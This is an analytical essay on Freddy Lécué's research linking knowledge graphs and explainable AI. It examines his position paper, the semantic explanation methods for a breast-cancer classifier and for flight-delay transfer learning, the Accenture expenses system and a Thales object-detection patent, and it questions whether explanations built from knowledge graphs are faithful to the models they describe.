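# Freddy Lécué on knowledge graphs and explainable AI

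## Lécué's argument that explanations need symbolic knowledge

Freddy Lécué is a computer scientist who specialises in knowledge representation and reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that encodes facts and rules so that machines can draw logical conclusions from them. He received his doctorate in 2008, has spent most of his career in company laboratories, and joined J.P. Morgan as an AI research director in 2022, according to his biography in AAAI's *On Explainable AI* (2023), the programme of a conference tutorial he co-taught. He argues that people need symbolic knowledge, which is expressed as named concepts and relations, to understand why a machine-learning system made a prediction.

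Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods that give people reasons for what an AI system predicts or does. Lending shows why they are needed. India's central bank requires lenders to give the main reasons in writing when they reject a loan application, but a bank may score applicants by adding together the outputs of several hundred decision trees, and no single line of such a model gives the reason for a rejection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this example and adopts the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models whose structure people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, and black boxes, which need a post hoc explanation, meaning one that accounts for a prediction afterwards without changing the model.

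Lécué mostly has in mind feature attribution, a family of post hoc explanations that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes two common tools for it, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one near a single prediction and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide the prediction among the features. Each feature's share is the change it makes to the output when it is added, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

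In an invented example, an image classifier labels a photograph "husky" with a score of 0.9. A heat map, the usual way to draw a feature attribution for an image, colours the pixels of the animal's face and, more strongly, the snow behind it. The score would be 0.1 with both regions blank, 0.3 with only the face visible, and 0.5 with only the snow visible. Adding the face therefore raises the score by 0.2 if the face comes first and by 0.4 if the snow is already there, and the average of the two, 0.3, is the face's Shapley value. The snow's is the average of 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.5. Together they make 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. The heat map shows a viewer where the evidence lay, but it doesn't name the regions, so the viewer has to work out that one bright patch is a muzzle and another is snow.

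The words would come from a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which things are nodes and named relations between them are links. For example, a husky *is a* dog, a dog *has part* muzzle, and a husky *has part* thick coat. *Knowledge Graphs for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which Tiddi, Lécué and Hitzler edited to encourage hybrids of symbolic AI and machine learning, credits Google with the term. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations, with rules from which a program can infer new facts. In the notation of description logic, the family of logics behind many ontologies, Husky ⊑ Dog means that every husky is a dog, and Dog ⊑ ∃hasPart.Muzzle means that every dog has a muzzle among its parts. Together, these rules imply Husky ⊑ ∃hasPart.Muzzle, although nobody entered that fact. A fact that follows logically from an ontology and the data described with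 it is called an entailment.

With such a graph attached, the classifier's answer could come with a sentence such as "a husky, which is a kind of dog, with a muzzle and a thick coat". Most people would probably understand that more easily than a patch of colour. But the sentence may not explain what the classifier did, and much of the value of Lécué's argument depends on whether it does.

### The position paper and its ten areas

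Lécué's *On the role of knowledge graphs in explainable AI* appeared in the journal *Semantic Web* in 2020 (volume 11, pages 41 to 51). The quotations and details below come from his original 2019 submission. He revised it before publication, after reviewers asked for more on what knowledge graphs could do.

Lécué asks how to build systems "able to expose explanation in a human-comprehensible way". He writes mainly for industries that run critical systems, and expects explanation to "increase acceptance and user trust". He is surprised that only a few people who work on ontologies and knowledge graphs have joined the machine-learning researchers trying to open their own black boxes. In an abstract for a 2021 talk, on the speaker page *Freddy Lecue*, he gives the example of a system that recognises an object as a mine because the object resembles earlier observations, but gives the operator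 no rationale that a person could use.

The paper follows the taxonomy by which AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, sorts papers submitted to its conference. For each of ten areas Lécué gives a research question, an explanation challenge, the existing approaches, their limitations and an opportunity for knowledge graphs. (Knowledge representation, his own field, has a place in the overview diagram but no section.)

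For classical machine learning, which here means everything except neural networks, Lécué starts from the usual division between global explanations of a whole model and local explanations of a single prediction. He grants that the rationale is already visible in linear regression, decision trees and a few other models. For the rest, practitioners have feature importance, plots of how the output changes with one feature, and tools such as LIME for single predictions. He objects that these methods explain predictions only through the features of the data, or at best offer examples, prototypes and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the output. He argues that explanation should go beyond correlation, which he takes feature importance to measure, and beyond numerical similarity, which he takes to be the basis of local explanation. Existing methods also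 treat data as flat rows of values with no links between them, whereas knowledge graphs "encode contexts, expose connections and relations, and support inference and causation natively".

Lécué suggests that a knowledge graph could shrink a large decision tree by replacing a combination of nodes with one concept. For example, a branch that tests for fur, then a muzzle, then a bark could become "dog" (the animal examples here are illustrations, not Lécué's). A graph could also change what counts as a neighbour in a local explanation. A white husky and a snowdrift may be close together when compared by pixels but far apart in a graph where distance is based on meaning.

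Lécué wants a more radical change for neural networks. Researchers at the time explained a network by scoring its inputs, inspecting its attention weights (numbers that set how strongly it draws on each part of the input) or training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. Lécué finds these explanations artificial and says they "do not represent any logic of the learning task". He blames the theory of neural networks, which derives a mathematical model through local optimisations. He therefore calls for new architectures that "natively encode explanation", with layers that represent logic and with the meaning of inputs and outputs built in. The knowledge graph would then be part of the network's design rather than an addition to a finished model.

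A figure in the manuscript illustrates the idea by placing a neural network for images next to a knowledge graph. Neurons in the network's first layer respond to simple shapes, those in the second to more complex structures, and those in the last to abstract concepts. In the husky example, a neuron active for muzzles would correspond to the node "muzzle", and the links of the graph would represent how muzzle, coat and dog are related. To get this from a real network, researchers would have to find out which neurons correspond to which concepts. Lécué points to network dissection, a technique that compares the regions of an image where a neuron is active with regions that people have labelled. Researchers would also have to show that the network relies on these neurons to classify images, for instance that switching off the "muzzle" neurons lowers the score for dogs. The figure doesn't include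 this step. Its caption is a question about the causal relationship between input, output and training data, which Lécué leaves open.

Heat maps like the husky's come from computer vision, where they are called saliency maps. Lécué objects that they "do not capture any semantics" and at best separate the factors in an image, leaving a person to interpret each one. That seems fair, but the opportunity he offers in this area is a list of research questions, with a footnote to the network dissection project's website and no method. One question is whether interpretable neurons reflect something real in the network or whether interpretations are "a chimera". Matching neurons to nodes depends on the answer, because if the meanings that people read into neurons are illusory, a graph of those meanings would be illusory too.

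Automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, is perhaps the area that best suits his proposal. Users want to know why the planner chose an action, why one plan is better than another, why it couldn't find a plan, or why it had to plan again. Planners can already explain their choices in terms of their own model, the actions and the initial situation, but only experts in the task can follow these explanations. A knowledge graph could put the difficult terms in context and summarize complex actions. Because the planner computes with symbols, an explanation in those symbols can describe what it did, and the graph is needed only to translate that explanation for users, whereas an image classifier provides no such explanation to translate.

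Lécué's proposals for the other six areas are shorter.

| Area | What needs explaining | Limitation Lécué sees | What a knowledge graph could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction and search | Which constraints to relax when they conflict | Computational complexity | Guide the search through logical links among constraints |
| Game theory | How much each player, or feature, influences the result | Only approximate solutions are feasible | Organise features and reduce the search space |
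| Uncertainty in AI | How variables in a probabilistic model depend on each other | Dependencies stay probabilistic, so people must interpret them | Tie hidden variables to content people can interpret |
| Robotics | Why a robot's solution differs from the expected one; how robots coordinate | Explanations are too fine-grained | Choose a level of abstraction and merge explanations from several subsystems |
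| Distributed AI | Conflicts between agents' intentions and beliefs | Ontologies help agents communicate but rarely explain their behaviour | Describe the agents' environment with common-sense knowledge |
| Natural language processing | Which words or entities drive a result; why a dialogue takes its course | Statistics of co-occurrence and correlation | Add a layer of meaning and clarify obscure terms |

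Some of these opportunities have little to do with explanation. For example, a graph that groups features could greatly reduce the computation for exact Shapley values, which require every subset of the features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets. But a faster calculation doesn't give the user any reasons. Lécué partly concedes this when he notes that earlier work on structured models improved scalability without necessarily improving explainability.

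### Testing the steps

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Current methods explain a prediction only with features of the data, or with examples and counterfactuals built from them.
2. Correlation and numerical similarity, which is what those methods deliver, are not reasons.
3. Knowledge graphs carry context, relations and inference.
4. So knowledge graphs can bring explanations closer to human understanding.

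The first step of the argument describes XAI as it stood in 2019. Its criticism of feature attribution still holds up. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), which deals with mortgage approval, finds that numeric attributions often fail to give a broad audience a coherent account connecting the facts of a case to the decision rule. But the step is out of date as a description of the field. *Explain AI Models*, a 2025 tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presents feature attribution as one of three lines of work. The others are data attribution, which analyses how training examples shape a model's behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies what a model's internal components, such as the neurons in Lécué's figure, contribute to its output.

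Lécué's remark about correlation conflates the question of why the animal in the photograph is a husky with the question of why the classifier answered "husky". Snow doesn't make the animal a husky, but it may be most of the reason for the classifier's answer. If blanking the snow drops the score from 0.9 to 0.3, then the snow helped cause that score, even though it is a poor basis for identifying a breed. A method that changes the input and observes the output tries to find what causes the model's answer, so "correlation" understates its aim. It is less certain that the method succeeds. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) counts LIME and attention among the techniques that often produce explanations that are convincing but misrepresent how the model behaves.

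The word "natively" is the weak point of the third step. A knowledge graph can hold a link named "causes", but the link shows only that some person or program added it, and the same graph could hold "snow causes huskies". To establish that one thing caused another, a researcher needs an intervention, or data and assumptions that can stand in for one. Inference does not establish causation either, since a program may correctly infer fire from smoke although the fire causes the smoke. Lécué is more careful about neural networks, saying that new architectures "should embed" causation. He later co-wrote *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, which ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Lecue, Freddy*, dates to 2024. Even without causation, the third step offers context, named relations, and inferences that a reader can check link by link.

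### Readability and faithfulness

The last step of the argument is the least supported. An explanation is readable if people can follow its words and concepts, and a knowledge graph can plausibly help with that. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the model's output. Whether it helps anyone, say by letting them catch an error, is a separate question that has to be tested with people.

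In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew a closely related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. Plausibility requires more than readability, since a readable explanation may convince nobody, but neither guarantees faithfulness.

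In the husky example, the classifier relied mainly on the snow, according to the Shapley values, but the sentence from the graph mentions a muzzle and a thick coat. That sentence is true of huskies, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know whether the classifier would still work on a husky asleep on a carpet. It follows from the label "husky" and the rules of the ontology, so a program could write it without opening the image or the model, and would write the same sentence for a network with random weights that gave the same answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Julius Adebayo and colleagues that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights. Lécué gives the 2018 paper as his reference for saliency maps.

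The four steps do not rule out a caption generated from the label, and by their standard such a caption would count as a success. Lécué does not propose anything that crude, however, and matching neurons to concepts would at least require examining the network.

The logical character of an ontology helps less here than one might hope. *State over Tokens* (2025) observes that the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers can be a valid derivation of the answer without being the computation that produced it. Likewise, an entailment can prove that huskies have muzzles without showing whether a muzzle played any part in the prediction.

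Lécué hopes that explanation will increase trust. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and warns that such explanations may make users worse at detecting errors. These studies show that more trust is a poor measure of a good explanation, but they concern text from language models, and explanations from knowledge graphs may not have the same effect.

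Lécué has a point about the opposite failure, in which an explanation is faithful but people can't understand it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a program that puts a network's internal activity into words, which a second program then turns back into the activity. The two programs could end up using a private code that the second can decode but a human reader can't. That text would be no use to a train operator or a loan applicant, however faithful it was.

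How much the faithfulness problem weakens his argument depends on where the graph goes. If engineers build it into the model, so that the prediction has to pass through nodes such as "muzzle" and "coat", an explanation in terms of those nodes can be faithful, much as with Rudin's readable models. The engineers would still have to show that the nodes mean what their names suggest. If the graph stays outside and is used to explain a finished network, someone has to check each explanation against the network with a test it could fail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and the results can vary from one task or model to another. Lécué proposes both uses in the same paragraph, an inside graph for neural networks and an outside one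 for much of the rest, without separating what engineers would have to show for each.

The paper also reports no experiment. Lécué trains no model and tests no explanation on readers, and he hedges most of the opportunities he describes with "could" or "might". That is reasonable in a short survey of ten fields, but it makes his closing claim more surprising. He writes that significant progress in explainable AI "could only be achieved through combinations with semantic layers". Nothing earlier in the paper supports the "only", and later developments count against it, at least for readability. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* reports that financial institutions are now experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values and the output of rules into plain prose for call-centre staff. That prose carries the same risk of being plausible but unfaithful. Readable wording no longer requires a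 knowledge graph, but a graph can still add a fixed vocabulary with its rules written down, so that a person who doubts a link can look it up and dispute it.

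## Two methods that turn predictions into concepts

In 2018, two years before the position paper, Lécué co-wrote papers on two methods that put parts of its argument into practice. One explains a classifier's answer for a single case. The other explains why a model trained on one dataset does better or worse on another. Both methods use terms from an ontology in their explanations.

### Explaining a prediction by a generation

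In *Semantic Explanations of Predictions*, Lécué and Wu (2018) base their method on social science findings about what people want from an explanation. People tend to ask contrastive questions, such as why a model gave one answer rather than a particular other one, and they pick out the reasons relevant to them. The method therefore produces a short, ranked list of concepts for the answer the classifier gave, next to a list for the answer it didn't give.

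The running example is *Haberman's Survival Data* (1999), a public file on 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. It lists each patient's age, the year of the operation, the number of positive axillary nodes (lymph nodes in the armpit where doctors found cancer), and whether the patient lived at least five more years. The classifier is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k most similar patients in the training data and predicts the most common outcome among them. The prediction to explain is that a patient who had surgery in 1964 at age 30, with one positive node, would survive.

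The method first chooses training patients as evidence. Some are close neighbours of the test patient. Others lie on the convex hull, the smallest shape with no dents that contains all the points. In the example, 42 patients lie on the hull, and the method samples eight of them, spread out by age. A hull point at distance d from the test patient gets the weight 1/(1 + d), so a patient at distance 1 gets a weight of 1/2 and one at distance 9 gets 1/10. The method then collects evidence from the opposite class in the same way.

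Next it replaces numbers with concepts. It looks up each value in a large knowledge graph, such as DBpedia (which holds facts extracted from Wikipedia), and maps the category it finds to a concept in an ontology for the domain. Using the large graph as an intermediate step makes a match more likely. For a 35-year-old who had an operation in 1963 and no positive nodes, the values become TheSilentGeneration (here, people born between 1925 and 1941), OperationIn1960s and NoPosAxillaryNode.

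A random search then follows the ontology's links upward to find a few broader concepts that cover several of the narrow ones. Next, the method subtracts the concepts of the opposing class. In Lécué and Wu's example, if the evidence for an answer is "graduate student" and the evidence against it is "PhD student", the difference is "master's student". The difference between a positive concept P and a negative concept N consists of every concept D for which D ⊑ P holds and D ⊑ N does not. Finally, the method ranks the remaining concepts so that users can choose the reasons they find relevant.

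Before subtraction, the evidence for the 30-year-old's survival consists of three concepts: the Silent Generation (weight 0.9), an operation in the 1960s (0.7) and no positive nodes (0.5). The evidence for death includes the G.I. Generation (the cohort before the Silent Generation), operations in the 1950s and 1960s, and no positive nodes. Subtraction leaves only the Silent Generation, with a weight of 0.85, and its top-ranked contrast is the G.I. Generation.

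This is readable, but I doubt many doctors would prefer it to "the patient was 30".

 The operations all took place within about twelve years, so a birth cohort is mostly age under another name.

The loss of the node count matters more. The subtraction removes whatever appears in the evidence on both sides, however unequal the shares, and both sides include patients with no positive nodes. In the full data, 117 of the 225 survivors had no positive node (52%), against 19 of the 81 patients who died (23%). Only 23 of the survivors belonged to the Silent Generation (10%), against 6 of those who died (7%). The method therefore removed the concept that separates the two groups well and kept one that barely does. Doctors also treat the nodes as a major sign of how a patient will fare. *Management of the Axilla in the Era of Breast Cancer Heterogeneity* gives five-year survival as 82.8% with no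 positive nodes, 73% with one to three and 28.4% with thirteen or more. Keeping "no positive nodes" would also have been wrong, because this patient had one positive node. The method draws its concepts from the training examples and does not require them to be true of the case it explains.

The features that predict survival in patients may differ from those the classifier used, as with the snow behind the husky. But a k-nearest neighbours classifier is easy to check, since its reasons are the neighbours. By straight-line distance on the three raw numbers, the eight patients most similar to the 30-year-old all survived. The closest three were aged 30, 30 and 31 and had none, three and four positive nodes. A classifier that uses this distance and up to eight neighbours predicts survival because of these patients, and a doctor could understand that explanation without an ontology. If the patient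 had been 45, and so a member of the G.I. Generation, the three nearest patients would still all be survivors, so the change of generation that the explanation points to would not change the prediction of a classifier with k = 3.

Lécué and Wu wrongly treat the hull as the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where the answer switches from one class to the other. Suppose patients aged 30 and 40 survived and patients aged 50 and 60 died. A classifier that uses the single nearest neighbour switches its answer at 45, but the hull of the four points runs from 30 to 60, so its ends are the two patients furthest from the switch. *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (Eppstein, 2021) describes the real boundary for this kind of classifier as a set of walls, each halfway between two neighbouring points of different classes. Lécué and Wu's text defines a separate hull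 for each class, which would at least pick out the patients aged 40 and 50, but their example uses one hull for everybody. Separate hulls also fail when the classes overlap, as they do in the example's data, where two 45-year-olds with the same year of operation and the same node count had opposite outcomes.

One of the formulas seems to be upside down. To decide which concepts to keep after subtraction, the method computes the importance of a concept C as

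imp(C) = (1/n) Σ αᵥ · dist(C, Cᵥ),

where the Cᵥ are the n concepts found for the predicted class, αᵥ is the weight of each, and dist counts the links between two concepts in the ontology. Lécué and Wu introduce this as a measure of how closely a concept relates to the data, but it grows with distance. Compared with a single concept of weight 0.9, a concept one link away scores 0.9 and a concept three links away scores 2.7, so a minimum score would favour the remote one. Dividing by the distance, as they do in an earlier formula, would give 0.9 and 0.3. This may be only a slip in the write-up, and it would be easy to repair.

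The paper contains no user study or quantitative evaluation, and it supports its claim that the explanations improve human understanding with only the one example. But the general idea doesn't depend on these particular choices. *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj, 2021) later used ontologies to generalise the output of tools such as SHAP. That approach starts from scores measured on the model, so its concepts are more likely to reflect what the model used.

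### Explaining why one route helps another

The other method concerns transfer learning, which uses what a model learned on one task (the source) to improve a model for another (the target). Its most familiar form today is pretraining a model on a large general dataset and then fine-tuning it on a smaller one. Transfer doesn't always help, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines it as negative when the target model's error is higher with the source than without it.

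In *Knowledge-based Transfer Learning Explanation* (2018), Chen, Lécué and colleagues wanted to explain to people without machine-learning expertise why a particular transfer helps or harms. They predicted whether flights in the United States would leave late. Each task, or "learning domain", is one airline on one route, such as Delta from Chicago to Los Angeles. They used 92 domains, covering 10 airports and 11 airlines, each with 1,880 to 9,500 flights from 2010 to 2017. Each domain can serve as the source for any of the other 91, which makes 8,372 possible transfers.

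The model is a convolutional neural network, whose early layers learn features of the input and whose last layers turn those features into a prediction. Chen and colleagues train a network on the source, copy its early layers into a network for the target, and continue training on the target's data. In a "hard" transfer they freeze the copied layers, and in a "soft" one they let them change. The performance measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one. The specificity index (FSI) is the drop in performance under hard transfer compared with a network trained on the target alone, and the generality index (FGI) is the gain under soft transfer. The feature transferability index combines them:

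FTI = (ω₁ · FGI − ω₂ · FSI) / (ω₁ + ω₂)

Both weights are 1 in the experiments. If, to use invented numbers, the target's own network scores 0.70, hard transfer 0.68 and soft transfer 0.74, then FSI is 0.02, FGI is 0.04 and FTI is 0.01. With equal weights, FTI is the average of the two transferred networks' scores minus the score without transfer.

The explanations come from an ontology of flights and from DBpedia facts about airports and airlines. The program finds DBpedia entries by name, and "LAX" could match either Los Angeles International Airport or a song called "L.A. International Airport". The ontology has a rule that nothing is both a location and a song, so importing the song's facts would produce a contradiction, and the program rejects them.

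Chen and colleagues then look for three kinds of evidence. General factors measure how much two domains differ overall, using the shares of entailments that are true only in the target (new), only in the source (obsolete) or in both. A particular narrator is a single entailment shared by the two domains, such as the airline being a public company. A core context is a set of shared entailments, such as a large, listed airline flying to an airport in California. Any of these counts as evidence if its correlation with the FTI is at least 0.1 in absolute value and the p-value is at most 0.05.

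The paper's worked example of general factors is the transfer from Delta's Chicago–Los Angeles route to JetBlue's Los Angeles–New York route, which harms the target model. The source has 25,180 entailments, of which 23,187 (92%) are obsolete. The target has 13,412, of which 11,419 (85%) are new. The paper gives the number of shared entailments as 1,193, but that can't be right, because 25,180 − 23,187 and 13,412 − 11,419 both equal 1,993. The paper also divides by the sum of the two totals, which counts the shared entailments twice. The definition uses the union, which is 25,180 + 13,412 − 1,993 = 36,599. The shared rate is 1,993/36,599, or about 5.4%, instead of the 3.1% implied by the printed figures. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that the two domains have little in common.

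Across all transfers, the shares of new and obsolete entailments both correlate with the FTI at below −0.2. The share in common correlates positively, but at less than 0.08, so Chen and colleagues don't consider it good evidence for a successful transfer. Among single entailments, 11.3% correlate positively with transferability and 19.1% negatively. The correlations are higher for core contexts, but fewer of these pass the test as they get larger:

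| Entailments in the set | Average correlation of the most positive sets | Sets with p below 0.05 | Sets that qualify as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 to 0.35 | 19.9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.28 to 0.59 | 11.6% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 4.8% | 0.2% |

(The averages vary with how small a top group one takes.)

The background knowledge seems to help. Adding DBpedia facts to the flight data almost tripled the strength of the correlation for obsolete entailments. But when Chen and colleagues used only DBpedia facts and imported about 6,300 per domain instead of 615, the correlations for obsolete and shared entailments fell by about half.

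Most of these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation in transferability, and one of −0.2 accounts for 4%. With 8,372 transfers, even a correlation of about 0.02 has a p-value below 0.05, so for the general factors the significance test rules out only very small correlations. Such weak correlations are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that general factors "can successfully explain any negative transfers".

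The figure of 0.78 is high, but it is an average over the best of a huge number of candidates. 500 entailments can form more than 2.5 billion sets of four, and some of those will correlate with the FTI by chance. Only 4.8% of the four-entailment sets reach a p-value below 0.05, about what one would expect if none were related to transferability. Chen and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests and no check of the selected sets on new routes. For pairs, the share is 19.9%, well above the chance rate, so some pairs probably are related to transferability.

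Even that signal is uncertain, because the 8,372 transfers are not independent. Each domain is the target of 91 of them, and a target whose own network is poor may gain from almost any source. The method's scoring of shared facts makes this worse. For the fact "the airline is large", it uses only transfers from sources with large airlines, and compares targets that have large airlines with targets that don't. If models for large airlines gained from every source, large or small, the method would still attribute the gain to both airlines being large. To rule this out, one would also have to look at transfers from small airlines.

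Two examples in the paper also contradict each other. One attributes the harmful transfer from Delta to JetBlue to both airlines being small companies. The other attributes a helpful transfer, from the same Delta route to an American Airlines route between Chicago and San Francisco, partly to both airlines being big. Both explanations are easy to understand, but they can't both be right about Delta. The paper describes its evidence as "human understandable" but reports no test with human subjects.

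This method is more closely connected to the models it explains than the breast-cancer method is. The FTI comes from networks that Chen and colleagues trained, so the correlations would have changed if those networks had behaved differently. The evidence shows the routes on which transfer tends to work, but not which features the early layers learned or why those features were useful elsewhere. It also comes from only one application, which is a narrow base in this field. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* that there is still little consensus on which measures of transferability are reliable, and that small changes in an experiment can change how the measures rank.

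In a follow-up, *Augmenting Transfer Learning with Semantic Reasoning* (2019), Lécué, Chen and colleagues use similar measures to choose what to transfer. They describe each entailment by how much it improves the target's predictions, whether it contradicts the target's ontology, and how far the two domains differ. A boosting algorithm, which trains a series of simple models and reweights the data after each, then reduces the influence of source entailments that lead to errors. In the most ambitious test, they used London bus data to help forecast air quality in Beijing. AdaBoost, a standard algorithm, reached an accuracy of 0.68 with ordinary transfer, 0.85 with knowledge consistent with the target and 0.34 with inconsistent knowledge. Some of the gain did not come from transfer, since consistent knowledge also raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.73 when the model used no London data.

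These results concern accuracy, but the design also affects explanation. The entailments are now part of the model's input, and the algorithm's final weights show which of them drive the transfer. An explanation built from those weights would be much more likely to be faithful to the model than a generation label attached afterwards. Lécué and colleagues mention this only as a side effect and did not test such explanations on anyone.

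## Systems and studies from Lécué's work in companies

Lécué had built explanations into a working system before he co-wrote the 2018 papers. At IBM Research, where he worked from 2011 to 2016, he studied how a program could diagnose changes in an "ontology stream" (data that arrive over time and share one ontology). The program looked elsewhere in the data for facts that might explain an abnormal pattern. He then took the idea to the consultancy Accenture.

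### An expenses system at Accenture

*Explaining and Predicting Abnormal Expenses at Large Scale* (Lécué and Wu, 2017) describes AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Finance System), which flags unusual travel expenses and suggests a reason for each. It covered 191,346 Accenture employees, about half the workforce, and their trips to more than 500 cities in 2015. It stored the expenses along with concerts, conferences and other events from two public listings, and news reports from a third source. DBpedia and Wikidata, a similar store of facts from the Wikimedia projects, supplied concepts to describe the events and cities. These concepts let a program identify, for instance, a jazz festival in one city and a rock festival in another as music events.

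One of the paper's examples is a hotel bill of $550 in Austin, Texas, for 3 to 5 August 2015. AIFS first looks for expenses with a similar description, such as a $630 hotel bill from San Jose later that week. It learns rules from them and keeps those that hold often enough. The rule in the example flags a hotel bill as highly abnormal if the bill is higher than 90% of comparable bills, the employee's career level is 6 or below, and the city has at least six conferences that week. AIFS then checks that the conclusion doesn't contradict the ontology. It doesn't, so AIFS flags the Austin bill.

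To explain the bill, AIFS uses 8,324 abnormal expenses that experts had already explained. It looks for the cases whose context most resembles Austin's that week and borrows their explanations. Austin had 30 conferences, two concerts and many minor events, and AIFS shortlists only those that resemble events the experts had blamed for high bills in similar cities. The explanation has a broad level, such as "social dynamics", and a narrower one, such as music. (An event counts as business if more than five Accenture employees attend and as social otherwise, so a trade fair with four of them there would be social.)

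Lécué and Wu give no scores for this bill, but they do for another one from Austin, in October 2015. Social dynamics gets 89 points out of 100, the season gets 5, and the employee's own behaviour (which includes fraud), company events and the city's capacity get 2 each. At the narrower level, the explanation is a music festival. The score of 89 means that experts had given this kind of explanation for 89% of similar past cases. Nobody measured the festival's effect on the October 2015 bill itself.

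Events are also an awkward explanation for the expenses AIFS flags, because its rules compare each bill with others from the same kind of context, such as weeks with many conferences. If all those bills come from busy weeks, the conferences can't be the reason one bill is higher than 90% of the rest. They may well be the reason hotels in Austin were expensive that week, which an auditor could test by comparing what colleagues paid there in the same week and in the weeks on either side. Accenture had such data, but the paper reports no such test.

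A wrong explanation could easily go unnoticed, because one purpose of AIFS is to spare auditors from asking employees to justify their expenses. The employee may be the only person who knows whether the cheaper hotel was full.

Lécué and Wu compared the system's explanations with those of business experts. Precision, the share of the system's explanations that the experts also gave, was 89%. Recall, the share of the experts' explanations that the system found, was 78%. With only a tenth of the past cases available, precision fell to 22% and recall to 14%. The full model took 286 minutes to build, after which each explanation took just under a second on a single 16-core server. AIFS imitates experts well, but experts also supplied the cases from which it borrows its explanations. If they tend to blame festivals too readily, its explanations will repeat that error and still score well.

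It's hard to tell how much the semantic part contributes to the explanations, because the paper doesn't include a test without it. The closest test compares ontology languages. AIFS uses OWL EL, a restricted language that allows fast inference, and was 4.7% less accurate with it than with a much richer and slower language.

Lécué and Wu made a better comparison for forecasting, testing AIFS against an improved random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. AIFS was slower but more accurate, especially when it combined data about cities, employees and events. One of its forecasts put the average expense in Paris on 10 June 2016 at about $335, compared with the usual $191, and gave the opening match of the European football championship as the main reason.

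AIFS's flags are less reliable than its explanation scores might suggest. The paper reports 8.6% false positives (normal expenses that AIFS flags) and 9.7% false negatives with two years of data. If these are shares of the normal and the abnormal expenses respectively, and 50 expenses in 1,000 are abnormal, AIFS would flag and explain about 45 of the 50 abnormal expenses and 82 of the 950 normal ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

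According to Lécué and Wu, auditors and managers used AIFS every day, which is rare for a research prototype. They also project a "potential reduction" of 7.8% in travel spending if Accenture enforced the rules the system had learned. To measure an actual saving, the company would have had to compare its spending with and without the rules, ideally for two groups of employees over the same months. There's also some tension between the projection and the explanations, because if a festival really did cause a high bill, a spending rule can avoid the cost only if the traveller can stay elsewhere or go in another week.

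AIFS is better placed than the breast-cancer method to explain its decisions faithfully. Its main explanations are about why a bill was high, not how the system reached its decision. But the system decides by rules, so AIFS could explain a flag faithfully by showing the rule that produced it. A second interface, for the analysts who prepare reports for managers, partly does this. When an analyst clicks on an abnormal expense in the graph, the nodes for its explanation, its context and similar past cases blink. The analyst can then look at those cases and judge whether they really are similar.

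### Object recognition at Thales

In 2018 Lécué left Accenture and became chief AI scientist at a new Montreal research laboratory of Thales, the defence and transport electronics company. *Thales XAI Platform* (Lécué, Abeloos and colleagues, 2019) presents a platform for explaining machine-learning systems from what its subtitle calls "a knowledge graphs perspective". The two-page conference paper has little room for evidence that the explanations work.

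In his 2021 Knowledge Graph Conference talk, *On The Role Of Knowledge Graphs In Explainable Machine Learning*, Lécué presented a system meant to give a "human-like explanation" when it recognised an object of any class in a graph of 4,233,000 resources (entries for things or concepts). That number measures the size of the system's vocabulary, not the correctness of its explanations.

A patent from the same period, *Enhanced image object detection using semantic knowledge graph augmentation*, describes in detail how a graph can work with an object detector. It names Lécué, David Beach and Tanguy Pommellet as the inventors. The company's subsidiary Thales Canada owns the patent, which it applied for in February 2021 and received in the United States in September 2024. The idea had precedents, including a 2019 article on refining image classification with a knowledge graph, which is cited in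 the European Patent Office's record of the European application, *Method for Semantic Object Detection with Knowledge Graph* (2023).

The detector is a neural network that draws boxes around objects in a photograph and gives each box a label and a confidence score. In the version the patent describes most fully, the network can recognise 600 categories of object, and DBpedia has entries for 95% of them. A second program looks up links between these labels in DBpedia, for example that a paddle is an accessory of a boat. For each detection that scores above a threshold, the program adds up the scores of the linked objects also found in the picture. If the total is high enough, it raises the detection's score; otherwise, it leaves the score unchanged or lowers it.

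The patent's example is a photograph of people on the water:

| Object | Score from the network | Score after the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 66% | 66% |
| Man | 46% | 56% |
| Paddle | 50% | 74% |
| Second paddle | below 40%, not reported | 74% |
| Boat | below 40%, not reported | 58% |
| Lifejacket | below 40%, not reported | 52% |

The example doesn't quite match the method. In the patent, detections that score below the threshold receive no increase, and the threshold is 40% both for reporting an object and for raising its score. The boat, the lifejacket and the second paddle should therefore have stayed unreported. A lower threshold for the increase would fix this.

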